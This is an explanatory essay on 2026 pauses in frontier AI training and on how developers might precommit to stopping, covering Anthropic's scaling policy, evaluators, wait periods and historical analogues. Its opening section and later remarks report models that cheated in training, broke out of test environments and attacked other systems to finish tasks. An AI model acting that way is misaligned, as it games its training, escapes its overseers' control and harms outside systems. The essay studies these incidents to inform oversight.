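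The pause had a good technical reason. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to succeed at its tasks. Before this training, the same model had misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. Faulty environments were therefore a plausible cause of the summer's incidents, though Anthropic does not think they were the only one. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed most reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

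### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the most disputed pause of the year, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had done so because it had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment before training its next generation of models. It mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress on safety is not good enough by January.

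Anthropic had already mentioned the delay five weeks earlier, in its share-offering filing of 26 October. According to the blog Tech Trenches, the company wrote there that the delay was "more than a month" and said the reason was to protect the model's weights from theft. The essay added the dates and the work on alignment. Few people are likely to have noticed the mention in the filing, which has 93 pages of risks according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

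A company that delays pretraining can still run smaller experiments and train the models it already has. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although it held back some newer models from general release until it had better filters against misuse. But the delay was part of a larger effort. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley points out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Moving researchers slows a company's progress even if the date of a training run changes little.

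Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the essay, but the rise is very weak evidence about the cost of the delay. Investors had been able to read about the delay since October, before the shares were on sale. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was also adding Anthropic that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.

### Can anyone check it?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and need its computers for the later stages of training them. Anthropic would then give up nothing by announcing a delay, because the next pretraining run would have had to wait anyway.

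Amodei argues in his defence that six weeks is a long time in this race. He says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic leads its nearest American rival by three months, six weeks is nearly half of that lead. Against a Chinese rival 6 to 12 months behind, it is between an eighth and a quarter. METR also estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a full six-week stop would lose about as much progress as a 12-week stop the year before, though Anthropic lost less because it delayed only pretraining.

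We can tell from these figures that a real delay would be expensive, but not whether this delay was real. If Archimedes is right, it cost almost nothing and would have looked exactly the same to outsiders as a real one.

The filing is better evidence because a company can face legal action for false statements to investors. Tech Trenches, though suspicious, believes for this reason that Anthropic did move something. The delay made Anthropic look responsible in the November essay, but the company had little to gain from inventing it in the filing. It was about to sell shares, and it warned investors there that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

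A whistleblower could also expose a false claim. Jacob Young, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, thinks that using the announcement as cover for racing ahead would be so egregious that someone would speak out. That seems likely if Anthropic had secretly started the run, but less likely if it had only described an ordinary gap in its schedule in flattering terms, since employees might disagree about whether that was dishonest.

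It is reasonable to believe that Anthropic postponed a training run by more than a month. There is only Anthropic's word for how much longer the delay was, because only the company knows when the run would otherwise have started. It is even harder to check whether Anthropic met its standard for resuming. An investor could perhaps prove that a training run began in December, but could hardly prove in court that a model's alignment was not yet good enough.

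### Did a rival's threat recede?

No company seems to have paused because it thought a rival had become less dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic acted because their own models had broken out of test environments, become better at hacking or were cheating in training. No such problem prompted Anthropic's pretraining delay, but it was also meant to make the company's own work safer. In the simple model, the companies were responding to c, the harm of their own work, whereas Rotblat left because p had fallen.

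RogerDearnaley suspects that rivals did play a part in the pretraining delay. He guesses that Chinese companies had started to fall behind as American ones made their models harder to copy, so Anthropic was less worried that they would catch up. This may have made the decision easier, but Amodei did not give it as a reason. He mentioned the closeness of rivals only to show how much Anthropic stood to lose by delaying.

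In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic as also telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, which the company calls "closing the loop". A six-week delay is compatible with that goal, but a much longer one would not be.

### How hard was it to stop?

The pauses show that a frontier company can stop some important work while its competitors continue. OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models within days of an incident, and had to work out how to restart safely. Both companies accepted delays their managers would rather have avoided.

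The companies that paused had some advantages that may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to deal with escaped models in the same summer, so for part of that time each company's main rival was pausing too. Most of the problems also had practical remedies. Engineers can close a gap in a network and test whether it is closed, but nobody knows how long it would take to solve an alignment problem that has no known solution, so a company that promised to wait for one might have to wait for years.

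The pauses in training also mostly did not affect the products that earn money. The longest exception was Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from general release between February and June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. That is his own estimate, but the hold lasted about four months and delayed a product customers wanted to buy, so it is stronger evidence of willingness to make sacrifices than a six-week delay to a training run that customers would not have noticed.

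If Anthropic starts its delayed pretraining run on schedule in January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it met its new standard or simply reached the planned date. If it waits longer while OpenAI goes ahead, the delay will be harder to explain as an ordinary gap between training runs.

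## Can a developer bind itself in advance to stop?

Anthropic wrote the standard it must meet before starting its delayed training run, and can rewrite that standard at any time. Most promises AI companies have made about stopping have the same weakness. A company that wants others to rely on such a promise has to make it hard to break, and has to do so before it is tempted.

### Tying one's own hands

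In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs to be let go. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain precommitment, in which people restrict their own later choices because they expect temptation. The arrangement works because only the crew can untie Ulysses, and they can't hear the song.

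Amodei has predicted a temptation of this kind. Futurism's *The CEO of Anthropic Has a Framed Picture of a Giant Robot* quotes a 2024 interview in which he said that "halting a very powerful economic train" is possible only briefly and in extraordinary circumstances. Anyone who believes that should arrange a way to stop in advance.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that precommitment is also useful because it changes what other people do. A negotiator who can no longer make concessions may get a better deal, because the other side has to adjust. Similarly, a company that can't secretly restart its work gives its rivals less reason to fear stopping too.

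Schelling also described a clinic in Denver that treated people addicted to cocaine. A patient could leave the clinic a letter confessing to the addiction. A doctor, for example, might address it to the board that licensed him. The clinic tested patients at random and mailed the letter if it found cocaine. The doctor could have broken an ordinary promise to stay off the drug with little consequence, but once the clinic held the letter, a relapse could end his career.

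Whether such a promise holds depends on three numbers. Let g be the gain from carrying on, k the penalty for breaking the promise, and q the probability that somebody imposes the penalty. The promise deters only if

q × k > g

Suppose a developer would gain g = 10 by breaking its promise to stop, and would face a penalty of k = 15 with probability q. If q = 0.5, the expected penalty is 7.5, so the developer gains by breaking the promise. If q = 0.8, the expected penalty is 12, so the developer does better to keep it. The break-even probability is g/k, or about 67%. Raising k also helps, but only up to a point, since people may be unwilling to impose a penalty that would destroy a company, which lowers q.

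The gain from carrying on, g, may also grow after the promise is made. With k = 15 and q = 0.8, the promise fails once g passes 12, and an AI company's g rises as its models become more valuable. A company that can amend its promise can escape it even more easily. If amending it does the company only r of harm, through bad press and perhaps a few resignations, the company will never accept a loss greater than r to escape. With r = 3, the promise fails whenever g is above 3, however severe the official penalty.

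Elster later became more doubtful about applying the Ulysses story to politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he pointed out that people who write constitutions often want to bind others rather than themselves. AI companies that ask for regulation invite the same suspicion, although a law that also binds the company proposing it is at least partly a precommitment.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

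Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg, explains that a level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably, and in no more detail than a web search would. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use one.

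Anthropic promised to pause training if its models were about to outgrow its safeguards. This was a proper stopping condition that applied regardless of what rivals did, except in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. But Anthropic itself judged whether the condition had been met, and its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no financial stake in the company.

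The policy did affect the company's decisions. In February 2025 safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion, and competitors were about to release their own models. Amodei ordered more tests anyway. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the delay "painful", according to Infobae, though it was short.

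Anthropic also kept changing the policy. In October 2024 it made the policy more flexible but kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, according to the announcement reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied level 3 protections, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required stopping certain insiders from stealing a model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to weakening the standard at the last minute. The change may have been sensible, but its timing gave outsiders good reason to trust the older version more.

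On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Under version 3.0 of the policy, it would consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

Anthropic's main reason was that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. It had also found that the science of testing was too immature to show whether a model had crossed some of the thresholds. And the highest levels required security that no company could provide without help from governments, which had not come.

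Critics replied that Anthropic had known about its competitors in 2023. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do is valuable mainly when rivals are close, which is when Anthropic withdrew it. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the risk reports but told Time he was worried about losing the tripwires. Without them, the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that raises the alarm.

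The critics are right that the 2023 pledge did not bind Anthropic. The company's potential gain from breaking it had risen enormously, and by June 2026 a funding round had valued the company at close to $1 trillion, according to Scientific American. The penalty for rewriting the policy stayed small. In Anthropic's defence, openly withdrawing a promise is better than keeping it on paper and planning to break it. But for more than two years, people who trusted the pledge had less protection than they thought.

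In April 2026 Anthropic gave its independent governance body a bigger role in outside reviews of its risk reports, according to Signal and Syntax (2026). METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Outside reviewers can therefore influence what Anthropic publishes, but the company still decides whether to stop.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a programme or power on a set date unless someone renews it. A law's supporters then have to assemble a majority to keep it, whereas normally its opponents would need one to repeal it. For dangerous research, permission could lapse every six months unless a board voted to continue. Such a rule would at least have made somebody ask whether to continue the atomic bomb project after Germany's defeat, a question that Feynman says never occurred to him.

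In practice, legislators often renew the powers that come up for a vote. The table gives some American examples.

| Law | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act, 2001 | End of 2005, for 16 surveillance powers | After short extensions, Congress made 14 permanent in 2006 and renewed the other two |
| Those two powers, and a third from 2004 | Several dates from 2009 | Congress renewed them repeatedly, but let them lapse in March 2020 |
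| Section 702, foreign surveillance, 2008 | Several dates from 2012 | Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024 |
| Independent counsel law, 1978 | Every five years | It lapsed in 1992, returned in 1994 and expired in 1999 |
| Assault weapons ban, 1994 | September 2004 | It expired |

The surveillance powers probably lasted so long because the agencies using them also held most of the evidence about whether they worked, and no legislator wanted to be blamed if an attack followed a lapse. A board voting on whether AI training may continue would face similar pressure. The people who know most about the work usually want to continue it, and they can warn that a rival will win if permission lapses.

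The deadlines still had some effect. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Two years later, an approaching deadline forced Congress to act, and it ended that collection as part of the renewal. Texas has reviewed its state agencies under a sunset law since 1977, and in several hundred reviews it has abolished roughly 40 of them outright.

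A sunset clause makes dangerous work stop by default only if it ends the permission to do that work. The assault weapons ban was a restriction, so its sunset clause removed a safeguard. Most of the AI pauses in 2026 were also temporary restrictions, after which the companies expected to resume.

### The heart-drug trial that stopped early

In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, so many doctors prescribed them. In 1987 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether the drugs saved lives.

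As in most large trials, an independent monitoring board examined the results as they came in, while the doctors treating the patients did not know who was getting a drug. The investigators were so confident that they had planned to test only whether the drugs helped. The board added a boundary for harm. By the spring of 1989, after an average of about ten months, the results were:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
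|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat, or cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 people who took the drugs. The institute stopped both drugs on the board's recommendation. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until 1991, when it too seemed to be causing early deaths. No doctor could have discovered the harm from their own patients, because a death after a heart attack looks the same whether or not a drug caused it.

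Boards need rules for stopping because anyone who checks the results often enough will see an alarming difference by chance. If a drug has no effect and the board checks five times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Many trials therefore set stricter thresholds for early checks. In one common design with five checks, the difference must exceed about 4.6 standard errors at the first check, but only about 2.0 at the last. The trial's planners choose these thresholds before they have any results.

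A monitoring board usually only advises, and the sponsor decides. But a sponsor that ignored a warning like the one in CAST would have to explain itself to regulators and ethics committees, so both q and k are high in the precommitment model. The institute also had no drug to sell, so its g was low.

Such a board would have a harder job at an AI company. It could not compare a world with a new model to one without it, or wait for a catastrophe and count the deaths. But it could set limits on countable events, such as a model's attempts to escape from a test environment. People without a stake in the model could see those results at the same time as its developers.

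### Three pauses in biology

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with containment suited to its risk.

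In 2011 two laboratories made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, 39 researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work. The pause lasted a year, and the researchers ended it themselves, saying that they had explained the benefits of the research and that governments had had time to review their rules. Scientists with American funding still had to wait for new US guidelines.

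The American government started the third pause in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories. It suspended new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or deadly. It lifted the suspension in December 2017, once it had a system for reviewing individual proposals.

| Pause | Who could end it | Grounds for ending it | Length |
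|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | The scientists | Agreement on containment | 7 months |
| H5N1 | The scientists | Their view that the pause had served its purpose | 12 months |
| Gain-of-function | The US government | A new system for reviewing proposals | 38 months |

The recombinant DNA pause had the clearest purpose, and the scientists seem to have kept to it. The H5N1 pause shows the problem with letting researchers decide when to resume their own work, though they waited much longer than they had promised. The government could enforce its own pause because it controlled the funding, but it could only ask privately funded scientists to join, and it had no power over laboratories funded by other countries.

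Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Asilomar as a success but warns that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves as scientific ones can. The timing supports this, since the pause on recombinant DNA research ended before Genentech, the company that turned the technology into an industry, was founded in 1976. AI companies, by contrast, would be pausing after their industry was already built.

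### Evaluators who can report but not stop the work

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing AI companies have to a monitoring board. They work inside a company and see much of what its staff see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model start too late. The attack on Hugging Face came from models still in development, and many risks depend on how a company monitors its models.

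In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material. Some other evaluators have less freedom, including SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks and needs approval to publish.

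Under this arrangement, METR can report that a model is dangerous but can't order Anthropic to stop training it. This raises q, the chance that a broken promise is discovered and harms the company, but doesn't raise k.

METR had already tested how much outsiders could learn when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish describes that assessment as separate from the embedding scheme. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies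 go faster.

The second reason is a good one, since publishing a recipe for faster AI development would defeat the purpose. But the access still revealed how close the speedup was to a factor of two, which nobody else would have known without an outside reader. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

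Anthropic's policy has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold itself seems to have been crossed, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a clinical trial, a crossed boundary would bring a recommendation to stop, which the sponsor would have to answer. Here, Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis.

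### Waiting before the next model

On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

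The comparison fits because the wait has little effect when progress is slow and a large one when it is fast. Suppose each generation of models normally takes 120 days to produce the next. The table shows how much a wait would reduce the number of generations per year if no useful work on the successor happened during it.

| Wait | If a generation takes 120 days | If AI cuts this to 30 days | Most generations possible per year |
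|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% fewer | 32% fewer | 26 |
| 60 days | 33% fewer | 67% fewer | 6 |
| 90 days | 43% fewer | 75% fewer | 4 |

Even if AI could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year. In practice, the wait would slow progress less, because older models could keep working on the successor in the meantime. A company could also weaken the wait's effect by making each generation a bigger improvement, or by describing capability research as safety research.

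The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait over time. Anthropic could also shorten or abandon it. The rule is better than a vague promise to be careful because it is easy to understand and an evaluator inside the company could check it. But it is not a stopping condition, because after 14 days Anthropic may use the model whatever its researchers have found, unless it decides otherwise.

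Amodei's legal minimum would be harder to escape, since a company can't amend an Act of Congress. An agency with the power to extend the wait could act as a third-party trigger, but the company could still resume by default unless the agency acted before time ran out. A stricter law would keep the model out of capability research until the agency approved that use.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September has much wider support. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it alongside President Trump. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The controls should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases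 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

But while the Accord obliges companies to fix problems, it names no finding that would require them to stop. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no common auditor or single testing method. No one can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, which also reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign.

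In the model, k therefore represents little more than embarrassment. The Accord might still matter later. Its signatories agreed to develop common standards and accepted that these might become law, so they would then find it hard to argue that outside audits were impossible.

### Agreements that wait for enough signatures

A company that fears stopping alone could sign an agreement to stop that takes effect only when enough rivals have signed. Signing early would carry little risk, and refusing would suggest that rivals were not the company's only reason for continuing.

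The chance that enough rivals agree depends heavily on how many are required. In the earlier example of five rivals, each independently 80% likely to agree, the chance is 33% if all five are required, 74% if four are, and 94% if three are.

Two treaties show what can happen under strict and looser conditions for taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until all 44 named states ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, needed only 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It took effect on schedule in 1989. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

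An AI agreement could require signatures only from the companies with most of the world's AI computing power, instead of from every company. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation, which would shorten the list of necessary signatures, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. Once the agreement was in force, a company might gain more by secretly breaking it than it would have gained by racing before, because its competitors would have slowed down. The agreement would therefore still need inspections and penalties.

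### Rigid rules

A fixed rule can be wrong. A company might promise to stop when a model passes a certain test, then discover that the test measures something harmless. The 2026 version of the RSP was partly a response to thresholds that nobody knew how to apply.

Medical monitoring boards deal with this by treating their statistical boundaries as guides and letting members use their judgement. This works because the members, not the sponsor, make that judgement. An AI company could keep the right to amend its rules but delay any change that loosens them, for example by six months, while letting stricter rules take effect at once. If Anthropic had accepted such a delay in 2023, it could still have dropped its pledge to pause, but the pledge would have remained binding until August 2026.

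There would also need to be an exception for emergencies, and someone other than the company would have to decide when it applied.

### Who controls the judge?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan depends on the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei says plenty about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. He also shares The American Conservative's fear that the rules would favour established companies, which would help write them.

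Evaluators can be captured too, because AI companies choose them and control their access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold the company's equity or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it model access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). This is a much weaker tie than a fee, and METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings counts in its favour. But an evaluator that needs access to do its work could lose it by offending the company that provides it.

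On thezvi, Mowshowitz says the audits need "teeth", and he thinks a determined company could probably game any requirement for risk reports. He also thinks the companies have not delivered the full access they promised.

No judge will be perfectly independent, and the institute that ran CAST chose its own monitoring board, but letting an AI company judge itself is the most complete form of capture. It helps if someone other than the company appoints the evaluators and pays them from a common fund, if their terms are fixed, and if several organisations see the same data. These measures would cost little compared with the company's other expenses.

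### Competition law

Rivals who agree to delay their products may break American competition law even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its defence that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

A pledge that takes effect when enough companies have signed is still an agreement between competitors, so antitrust law is an obstacle to it. The companies could ask Congress for an exemption, or ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge their plan. They could also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, since petitioning the government is generally protected.

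A company acting alone avoids most of this. Anthropic could give an outside evaluator the power to extend its 14-day wait without consulting OpenAI.

### Rivals who are not bound

The hardest objection is that a company that binds itself may lose to one that doesn't. A sceptic told Scientific American in June that, even leaving China aside, "Elon Musk would never slow down". Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic is only about three months ahead of its nearest American rival, a 90-day wait for Anthropic alone could erase its lead.

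This is a good argument against a company binding itself to a long stop with no exceptions, but a weaker one against a short stop or a law that covers every American company. A company could also promise to stop for up to a year if its models crossed a danger threshold, unless a named rival without comparable safeguards was about to overtake it.

Anthropic's current policy already has something like that exception, since Anthropic would consider a delay only if it had a significant lead. But Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant. If METR or a government agency decided instead, Anthropic would still be protected against a reckless rival but could not invent one to justify continuing.
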